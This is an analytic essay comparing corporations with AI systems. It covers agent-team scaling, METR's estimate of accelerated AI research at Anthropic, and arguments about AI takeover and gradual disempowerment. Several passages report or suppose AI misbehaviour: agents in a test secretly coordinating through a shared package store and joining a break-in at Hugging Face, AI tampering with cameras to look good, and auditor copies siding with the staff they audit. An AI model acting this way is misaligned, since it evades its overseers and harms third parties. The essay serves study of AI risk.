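The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how many more tokens a team of AI agents needs to finish a job sooner than one agent would. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to perform equally well. Each of the four therefore did half as much work as the single agent, and since they worked at the same time, the team could finish in half the time. In general, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents improves results only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. A team of *N* agents then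 works about *N*^*λ* times as fast as one, with *λ* (lambda) between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. The table applies this to a job that would take one agent 100 hours.

| Agents | Hours needed, *λ* = 0.5 | Total agent-hours | Hours needed, *λ* = 0.7 | Total agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 38 | 152 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 4 | 398 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3,162 | 0.8 | 794 |

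The table is based on the doubtful assumption that the same rule holds for teams of every size. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) found that success rose with the number of agents in results for one, four and sixteen agents on two tests, but cautioned that so few data points don't establish a scaling law. Amdahl's law also applies to copies, so the part of a task that must be done in sequence limits how much adding copies can speed it up.

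Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly increase speed and add little ability to solve harder problems. This is a fair summary of the measurements, but speed and ability are harder to separate in practice. If one agent would need thirty years to solve a problem, a company would call the problem unsolved, and a team that solved it in a month would look much cleverer.

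### Larger teams and newer models

Most of these results come from small teams, but *Agensh* (2026) gave up to 1,024 agents, all running OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol, six hours for difficult software tasks. Averaged over five tasks, the share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with eight, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of the tasks, based on the document converter pandoc, it rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

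So newer models can work in much larger teams without hindering each other enough to worsen the result. But in the last step on the pandoc task, using eight times as many agents added only four points. The large teams had the same amount of time as the single agent but far more computing power, so these figures don't contradict the finding that one agent often makes better use of a fixed budget. Anthropic has tested teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that scores there also rose by less and less as the teams grew.

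A search for an unusual state of matter gave a similar result. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared communicating agents with isolated ones that had the same instructions, tools and quota. The communicating agents did better, partly because they could build on each other's findings. On one version of the problem, the best score was 7.1 with five agents, 10.6 with 18 and 10.8 with 48. These numbers are rough, since a separate campaign with 18 agents reached only 4.4, but most of the benefit of adding agents seems to have come well before 48.

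Better organisation can improve results without any change in the model. *AutoSwarm* (2026) gave each agent a defined responsibility, stated in advance what an acceptable contribution was, and required a review before other agents built on it. Any competent manager would recognise these methods. Compared with ordinary agents, this raised pass rates on long programming tasks by 10 points for MiniMax-M3, 12.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 for GPT-5.6 Luna, though there were only two runs per model.

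It is unclear whether teams will matter more or less as models improve. *Avalon-M1* finds that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger, while Kim and Liu expect smarter models to increase the need for teams. Both may be right, because a stronger agent needs less help with a given task but can also attempt longer tasks, which usually have more parts to share out. Epoch AI's *why future ai agents will be trained to work together* predicts that the benefits of working in parallel will become too large to ignore as tasks get longer.

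### Why checkable work suits teams

Teams of agents should do best on work that divides into separate parts and is easy to check, such as writing out a known proof so that a computer can check it. A long proof consists of many smaller results, called lemmas, each with an exact statement. Once the statements exist, one agent can work on lemma 40 while another is still proving lemma 12, even if lemma 40 depends on lemma 12, because the first agent needs only the statement of lemma 12, not its proof. Agents can therefore work in parallel on reasoning that looks serial, with little need to communicate.

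The proof checker Lean also solves the problem of trust. It rejects an invalid step no matter who wrote it, so one agent's mistake can't spread through the proof the way mistakes did in Kim's teams. An agent can fail a hundred times, losing only computing power, and keep the attempt that passes. No coordinator has to judge which attempt is best, a judgement that groups of people often get wrong.

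Lean checks whether a proof is valid, but not whether its definitions mean what mathematicians intended, and a wrong definition can undermine every result that depends on it. A team looking for a new proof also has a harder job, because it can't assign lemmas in advance without knowing which ones it will need.

Few jobs in a firm are as easy to check and divide as this one. Programming comes fairly close, because tests catch many mistakes and a program can be split into parts that connect in agreed ways. Corporate strategy is at the other extreme, because nobody can check a plan to enter the Brazilian market line by line, and each part of the plan depends on the rest.

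Teams of agents have also found new proofs, but it is hard to tell how much the teamwork contributed. The group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, had around ten thousand agents running at once. *Avalon-M1* notes that human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we don't know whether one agent with a long time to think could have found the same proof.

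Imas and colleagues report that in a podcast interview in September 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimated that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs were due to coordination between agents, and the rest to the ability of single agents to work on something for a long time. This is an informed guess, not a measurement, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit when the abilities of a team's members limit what the team can do. But Brown works for a company that runs some of the largest teams of agents, so he has little reason to play them down.

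Coordination may improve, because developers have only begun to train for it. Epoch AI points out that developers often still assign each agent its role by hand. OpenAI's researchers say that agents trained as a team easily settle into working separately, because each can get some reward that way, while cooperation is rewarded only when the others cooperate too.

### What copies have in common

A thousand copies of one AI lack the range of backgrounds that a thousand hired people would bring. Imas and colleagues point out that copies are good and bad at the same things, so a team of people with complementary skills can sometimes beat a team of copies, even if each copy is more capable than the average person.

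Correlated errors limit how much a group gains by averaging its members' estimates. If the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average from a very large group is only about as accurate as the average from 1/*ρ* independent people. If the errors of an AI's copies had a correlation of 0.8 on some question, the average of a million copies' estimates would be about as accurate as the average of 1.25 independent estimates.

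Copies of a language model do differ a little, because each chooses its words partly at random. That is why the vote in Choi's study beat a single answer by almost eight points. But this variation mainly helps the vote correct occasional mistakes. If the model has learned something false, most of the copies will repeat it and the false answer will win.

Review has the same weakness, because a copy that checks another copy's work can catch a miscalculation but is likely to accept an assumption it would have made itself. A proof checker like Lean is so useful to a team partly because it doesn't share the agents' blind spots. Sameness also helps attackers. A message that tricks one copy into paying a false invoice will probably work on all of them, whereas one that tricks a human employee may not work on the next.

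Firms can try to make the copies different, usually by telling one that it is an engineer and another that it is a critic. Genewein and colleagues consider most specialisation of this kind superficial. They think today's teams gain mainly from working in parallel, and leave open how much near-identical models can gain from working together in other ways. Patel expects firms to train separate models for separate jobs. That would bring back real expertise and perhaps different blind spots, but the models would no longer be exact copies, so they might find it harder to pass their working state to each other. A firm could also combine models from several developers, which might have the same drawback.

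### Whether copies want the same thing

Patel claims that a firm of copies would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, because they would all work only for the company's profit. He is right that many of the usual conflicts would disappear, since copies have no families to support and own no land near the company's oil wells.

But an AI's behaviour depends on its instructions and what it has seen, as well as its training. If one copy is told to cut the cost of a chair and another to make the chair last, they will disagree much as the managers did in Cyert and March's furniture company. Even copies with the same goal can face Pettit's discursive dilemma, because his directors disagreed only about facts, and so can copies that have read different files. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that a fully automated corporation could hold beliefs and aims distinct from those of the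 agents in it.

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that a group of well-behaved models won't necessarily behave well. Imas and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 that supports this argument. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation on a cybersecurity test, discovered that they shared access to a store of software packages. They used it as a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages, many of them based on a false belief about how the test would be graded. About 700 of the agents then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

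Imas and colleagues present this as a failure of coordination, since the agents didn't do the work they had been given. But it was also a success of a kind, because hundreds of agents found each other, agreed on a plan and carried it out without a manager, even though the people running the test didn't share their aim.

Patel sees a version of this problem at the top of the automated firm. Its AI staff would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, monitoring would become much harder just as the managers became much more capable. The shareholders could hire another AI to audit the firm, but a copy of the staff would miss the same problems and might side with them.

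## Whether a firm can improve its own thinking

Firms constantly change how they work by hiring more capable people, training existing staff, writing better routines, buying better tools and moving work between departments. None of this changes how an employee's brain works. A modern bank clerk can keep about as many things in mind as a Victorian one could.

A firm can help its employees' brains work slightly better, for instance by serving coffee. In principle it could pay geneticists to produce smarter executives, but they would take more than twenty years to grow up and might then join a competitor. Hiring smarter people is faster, but it stops helping once the firm has the best people alive.

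### What firms learn from practice

Economists have measured one kind of improvement particularly well, which is what a firm learns by making the same thing many times. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% every time a factory's total output doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve and usually write it as

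*y* = *a* × *n*^(−*b*),

where *a* is the number of hours the first aeroplane takes, *y* is the number the *n*th takes, and *b* measures how fast the factory learns. For a saving of 20% per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the hundredth about 22,700 and the thousandth about 10,800.

By the thousandth aeroplane, the workers' brains haven't changed, but the factory has better tools, a better order of assembly and people who know what tends to go wrong. Some of the saving may come from new machines or larger orders, so the curve probably overstates the effect of practice alone.

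Firms also lose knowledge they have gained. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple (1990) studied American shipyards that built the same type of cargo ship during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its accumulated knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep about 3% of that knowledge. Peter Thompson (2007) used fuller records and put the loss at about 5% a month, which would leave 54% after a year.

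A firm loses some of its knowledge when staff leave. In a study of ambulance companies, Guy David and Tanguy Brachet (2011) found that staff turnover caused about twice as much forgetting as the fading of individual skills. Similarly, new managers at the Indian weaving plants dropped practices that consultants had taught their predecessors.

Knowledge lasts longer if a firm can store it outside people's heads. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) followed a car plant after it switched to new models. Defects per car fell by about two thirds in the first two months. A second shift started some weeks after the first and soon did about as well, despite having had far less practice. The plant had put most of what it learned into its equipment and procedures. A firm can do this with a task like fitting a door, but it is harder to write down how a good manager decides which car to build.

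### Why firms have not run away

One improvement can make the next easier. A software company that builds a better bug tracker will also find the bugs in that tracker sooner. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If each round made the next so much easier that progress kept speeding up, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which a system quickly becomes far more intelligent.

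Yudkowsky argues in Arbital that firms can't improve most of the basic algorithms behind their thinking, because their intelligence comes almost entirely from humans. He thinks firms that attempt something similar by reorganising tend to bog themselves down in bureaucracy and internal rules. An AI could change its own algorithms at a much lower level, so he expects it to gain far more from each round of investment in its own thinking.

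Others conclude from the history of firms that an AI that improves itself may instead make steady progress and then level off. Organisations already do many things better than any individual, and they have long spent money on analysts, computers and research to become better still, without causing an intelligence explosion.

This is a good reply to the claim that every system able to improve itself must explode, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that claim. Both sides can accept that firms improve themselves and that each improvement helps with the next, but they disagree about how much it helps.

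The learning curve shows how much learning helps in a factory. Suppose a fixed workforce takes a year to get from its 100th aeroplane to its 200th. To double the total again, it has to build twice as many aeroplanes with 80% of the labour for each, which takes 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 years. The next doubling takes 2.56 years, and the tenth takes almost 69. Each doubling would take even longer if the factory learned nothing, so learning does speed up further learning, but not enough to stop each doubling from taking longer than the last.

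In a runaway, each doubling of ability would take less time than the one before. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the last, the system would in theory complete infinitely many doublings within two years. A factory could match this pattern only if it saved more than 50% of its labour with each doubling of output. John Dutton and Annie Thomas (1984) collected 108 learning curves from industry, and the steepest showed a saving of about 45%.

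Genewein and colleagues call this kind of runaway growth hyperbolic. They point out that in any finite system, frictions normally slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when this slowdown would happen in AI research. The history of firms is a poor guide because those firms relied on human brains, which stayed the same.

### A firm that builds its own workers

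Comparing firms with AI leaves out firms that use their own AI to build better AI. Anthropic, for example, uses its Claude models in the research that produces the next ones. In October 2026 it published the prospectus for its planned share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that the core of the business plan is to close the loop of AI improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Arbital's remark that corporations show little interest in improving their own thinking doesn't fit Anthropic.

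The best public evidence on how well this works is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

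The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists how far the result depends on the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main measurement | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
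| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. The result may not apply to messier work, since most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

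METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

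Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work and was free to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. The finding that Anthropic has sped up is therefore fairly credible, though the exact factor could easily be wrong.

### The threshold Anthropic set itself

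The current version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in July 2026 and includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a company can reach this threshold either by having a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have before.

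The doubling counts only if automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The second condition matters to the dispute about runaway improvement because a runaway would require the pace to keep rising. A doubled pace could instead be a one-time gain, as when a factory buys better machines and then runs at a steady, higher speed.

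In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it.

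On 10 November Anthropic told American regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain.

Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. That makes its decision harder to check than METR's estimate. But there is good reason to count expectations, because test scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. It is also hard to guess which way the company might be biased, because looking fast helps a firm sell shares but can also invite new restrictions.

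### A hybrid and its limits

An AI company of this kind is a hybrid of a firm and an AI system. Its managers and scientists have ordinary brains and still need meetings, but AI models do a growing share of its thinking, and the firm can redesign those models. Anthropic can train a model with a larger working memory and replace every copy of the old one, whereas an oil company can't rebuild its geologists to hold a thousand facts in mind. As long as someone keeps the file, the firm also retains what the model learned in training, even if the model goes unused or employees leave for a rival. Yudkowsky's reason why firms can't explode in intelligence therefore applies only to the human part of the hybrid, as does the reassurance others take from the history of firms.

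The human part is only one of the things that limit it. Better AI also requires experiments, and these need computing power. Cotra uses this to estimate how much faster the researchers must be working. Suppose that half of Anthropic's progress comes from more computing power for training and half from better methods. If growth in computing power stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers find better methods by thinking of ideas and then testing them. In a simple model, the rate at which they do so is proportional to

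√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power doesn't change, tripling this rate takes nine times as much labour.

Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. She compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

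Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. So a speed-up much smaller than twelve times might produce most of what METR measured. Either way, a large gain in the speed of thinking produces a much smaller gain in progress.

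An AI company therefore has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments as its researchers speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar model, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by only about 2.1, while quadrupling both multiplies it by four. He calculates that if Anthropic expanded its computing for experiments in step with the help it got from AI, AI itself accounts for less than half of the acceleration, not 80%. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training, because experiments are a separate use of computing power.

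How to divide the credit is partly arbitrary, since the extra chips would be less useful without AI researchers to plan the experiments. But it matters for whether runaway progress is possible, because a company can improve its software as fast as its own research allows, while it has to pay for chips and wait for other companies to make them. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and he expects the company to need more.

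Extra computing power doesn't remove the limits on parallel research that Trammell described. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration did compound, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. The period METR studied is too short to show whether the acceleration will compound. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

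Amdahl's formula also applies to human decisions. If managers need two days to decide what to do after every ten days of research, making the research ten times as fast makes the whole project only four times as fast. The firm could save more time by letting AI make the decisions too. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company may lose track of some processes, making them hard for any group of people to understand and control. Anthropic still depends heavily on its staff. In November it reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers.

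## What the comparison shows about the danger of AI

People have lived alongside corporations for more than four centuries, and no corporation has wiped out humanity. Grace uses this fact in one of her objections to the usual argument for AI risk. She replaces "AI" with "corporation" and finds that the argument seems to work just as well, although its conclusion about corporations looks false.

### The case for AI risk, applied to firms

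| Step | AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that get things done are valuable | Corporations probably pursue goals, for the same reason |
| Bad goals | What these systems want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe | A goal such as maximising revenue is useful at first, but disastrous if a firm pursues it without limit |
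| Power | Systems with bad goals will take control of the future, either suddenly or by slowly gathering resources | Firms can do far more than any individual, so they will take control in one of the same two ways |

The second step, which is the most surprising, rests partly on the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and influence. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, the two become rivals. An agent that pursued its goal without limit would be everyone's rival for resources. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that includes everything people care about, or how to make sure that an AI adopts the goal its makers chose. Firms have both problems too, since no mission statement covers everything people value, and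 managers don't reliably pursue their firm's stated mission.

Philosophers say that an argument like this proves too much. An argument that a new bridge will collapse is weak if it applies equally to every bridge now standing. Either a step in the argument about AI is wrong, or the argument depends on an unstated difference between firms and AI.

Grace considers three such differences. Firms consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent. Firms may also not be smart enough or coherent enough to take over. But if one of these differences explains why firms are safe, the argument that AI is dangerous has to include it, and someone has to check whether it also protects us from AI. Grace thinks extinction from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no good reason to consider it overwhelmingly likely. Arbital warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that something is harmless because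 it has a precedent.

One could also reply that firms haven't finished taking over. Four centuries of experience with firms are strong evidence against the sudden version of the third step, but weaker evidence against the slow one. Still, people now live more than twice as long on average as they did in 1800, which is hard to reconcile with firms steadily taking the world away from them.

### Whether firms are simply too weak

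Two AI safety researchers replied to Grace in 2022 that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, because a firm contains few people, who share its aims only in part and are hard to coordinate. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. Even if they all wanted to conquer the world, they would face the rest of humanity, who are just as clever.

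The two researchers saw no such limit for AI. They expected people to keep building more capable systems, because some goals, such as ending all diseases, are very hard to achieve. Competition also makes goals harder. An AI that places adverts well enough to win an election is no longer good enough once the other party has one too. So even if the first superhuman systems couldn't overpower humanity, later ones could.

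The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. AI systems have proved theorems that the whole mathematical profession had failed to prove, and a developer can run as many copies of a system as its chips allow. Coordination is the weakest part of the case, since adding the last few hundred agents to the largest teams in published tests helped little.

Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Elephants are cleverer than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and AI systems may lack all of these. But the pay figures are for individuals in a society whose laws protect the less clever from the cleverer, so they are weak evidence about what millions of cooperating copies of an AI system could do.

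Grace points out that the danger depends largely on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own ends. If together they were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, they probably couldn't take over the world, but they probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Nobody knows where between these extremes the danger begins, and the threshold may rise as people use AI to defend themselves. A modern soldier could defeat many medieval ones but can't conquer a modern country alone, because everybody else has better weapons too. This is reassuring only if the AI systems that people use for defence actually serve those people's interests.

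### The human brake

Arbital gives the example of a firm that assassinates a rival's chief executive. If this earns the firm $1 billion and the executive who arranged it owns 0.1% of the shares, she gains $1 million and risks life in prison. The conflict of interest that lets managers waste shareholders' money also discourages them from committing murder for the shareholders' benefit.

A firm's employees can refuse to carry out a harmful plan, resign or talk to a journalist. Arbital notes that even tobacco companies consist of humans, who might object to a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. Firms also have to deal with rivals, governments and customers who think as fast as their own managers. Cases in which firms did enormous harm show most clearly how well these checks work.

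Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. In June 1757 its troops under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after conspiring with one of his generals. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it went on collecting them through the famine of 1769 and 1770. Its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that at least a third of the people had died and that revenue in 1771 had nevertheless exceeded that of 1768. (Modern estimates of the deaths range from little more than one million to ten million.)

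Few of the Company's employees balked, and many grew rich. Clive alone received about £234,000 after Plassey. In 1773, after the Company asked for a loan to avoid bankruptcy, Parliament passed its first law to supervise the Company's rule. The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, but the House of Lords acquitted him eight years later. There was no large-scale refusal until May 1857, when Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied and much of northern India rebelled. In 1858, a century after Plassey, Parliament transferred the Company's territories to the Crown.

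The tobacco industry relied on deception. In December 1953, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a joint response. The following month they announced in more than 400 newspapers that they believed their products were not harmful. In 1963 the chief lawyer of one company, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a private memo that nicotine is addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

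By then a paralegal had secretly copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's files, and the copies reached a professor and the press that spring. The company's former head of research, Jeffrey Wigand, spoke out on national television in 1996. In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the industry had deceived the public for decades. None of the seven executives went to prison. American health officials estimate that smoking caused more than 20 million premature deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2014.

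People can take decades to stop a firm from doing harm. They are most likely to stop a plan that would hurt those who have to carry it out, and least likely to when the victims are far away or die slowly. That may be enough to explain why no firm has tried to kill everyone, since such a plan would kill its own staff and their children.

The brake also depends on how many people know. Suppose 500 employees know a terrible secret, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody talks is 39% within a year and 99% within ten. If the firm replaces all but five of them with AI systems that never talk, the chance falls to 0.5% within a year and 5% within ten. The tobacco companies kept their secrets for so long that the real chance per person must have been much lower, but leaks would have been even rarer if fewer people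 had known.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that would break the law for their masters. They discuss an American judge's hypothetical in which a president orders an elite military unit to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse and could face prosecution if they obeyed, but an AI agent has no innate fear of prison.

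An AI could also refuse more reliably than people do. If a developer successfully trained it to reject criminal orders, nearly every copy would reject them, whereas a boss with human employees can keep looking for someone more willing. A firm of copies therefore replaces thousands of separate consciences with something close to one, and its conduct depends heavily on whether that one is good. The evidence so far is worrying, because hundreds of agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face and any reluctance among the others did not stop it.

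Rivals may also provide less protection. Arbital describes two AI projects, one two months ahead of the other. If the leader's AI can do research a hundred times as fast as people, that lead equals nearly 17 years of human research. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, and at that rate a two-month lead would amount to only four months of progress at the old pace. For now, competitors and governments still have time to react, and they would lose it only if the acceleration continued.

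### Incoherence and overlapping goals

The East India Company also casts doubt on the idea that firms are safe because they are incoherent, since it conquered much of the Indian subcontinent without a consistent plan. Its directors in London often opposed expensive wars that its officers in India fought anyway, and in 1772 it was close to bankruptcy while many of its former employees were rich.

Grace's point about coherence concerns a more extreme danger. She describes a range of systems, starting with a thermostat. A cleverer system might also open and close the windows, and one whose only goal was to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit might build a mining empire to pay for it. Grace suspects that most buyers will want something in between. Employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI that runs Walmart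 might plan and forecast like a good executive but never consider manipulating everybody's brains, because it didn't learn that kind of behaviour.

Her critics answer that achieving a goal nobody has achieved requires a new method, and that many new methods involve gathering resources or manipulating people. This argument became more convincing in 2026, when AI systems proved results using methods that experts considered bizarre. Strange methods are harmless in mathematics because a proof checker can verify the result, but a company that asks an AI to double its profits has no comparable check.

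Firms may also be fairly safe because their goals overlap with other people's. Grace thinks AI goals could be close enough to human ones too. AI systems that learn from photographs don't produce faces without noses, which would look terrible, and they might learn human values equally well. The critics worry about a different kind of error, in which an AI behaves well in ordinary situations and terribly in a few unusual ones. If its training rewards whatever looks good to people, it might learn to tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine. The tobacco industry did something similar when it funded research to make cigarettes look less dangerous.

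### Governments as the stronger comparison

Another objection to Grace is that she chose the wrong organisations. If the most powerful AI systems are the most dangerous, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, and the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any firm. Governments have a much worse record than firms. They killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century, through wars, massacres and famines that their policies caused, and they built enough nuclear weapons to destroy much of civilisation.

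Firms have a good record partly because governments control them. No government would let an oil company keep its own nuclear missiles. The East India Company did so much damage partly because it had become a government itself, with an army and the power to tax, and for a long time no stronger authority controlled it in India. There might be no stronger authority to control a superintelligent AI either.

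Yet governments haven't caused human extinction either, so Grace could restate her argument with "government" in place of "corporation". No government has ruled the whole world, and none has lasted forever. People inside governments have also restrained them. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The record of governments therefore makes powerful organisations look more dangerous, and removing people from them more worrying.

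### Institutions that no longer need people

Another reason for firms and governments to treat people tolerably is that they need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this reason even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product, but also just by being needed. A state that lives on its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. The paper compares a future run by AI with states that live on oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens.

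In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, but wages fall to 10% of it. Workers now receive 100 units instead of 60, so they are richer but have lost most of their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If wages instead fall to 2% of output, workers receive only 20 units. They might then be unable to afford land or energy that AI companies also want, which would be absolute disempowerment.

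The government could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that power in one area can be used to gain power in another, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to influence laws and public attitudes.

This answers Grace's puzzle better than the human brake alone. A firm that needs workers and customers has a reason to keep people alive and reasonably prosperous, even if no employee refuses an order. A firm that used AI for its work and sold mainly to other AI-run firms would not have that reason.

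*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that somebody will still own the AI. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to their human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It is therefore more likely that a few people end up with nearly all the power than that everybody loses it. If the AI was well aligned, the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lost control themselves. The essay guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

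The objection is good, but people who don't own an AI company can take little comfort from it. Ownership also guarantees less control than it seems to, as shareholders know from dealing with managers who understand the business better than they do.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people who feel threatened organise, and they can change how a society uses a technology or reject it. The history of firms supports him, since public pressure eventually restrained the East India Company and the tobacco industry. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance will be most effective while institutions still depend on human work, which is also when the danger is hardest to see.

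### Corporate law as a model for controlling AI

Societies control firms in several ways, including liability for damage, audits and, in extreme cases, dissolution. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the law regulates corporations by regulating the people who act for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat AI systems as legal persons in the same way.

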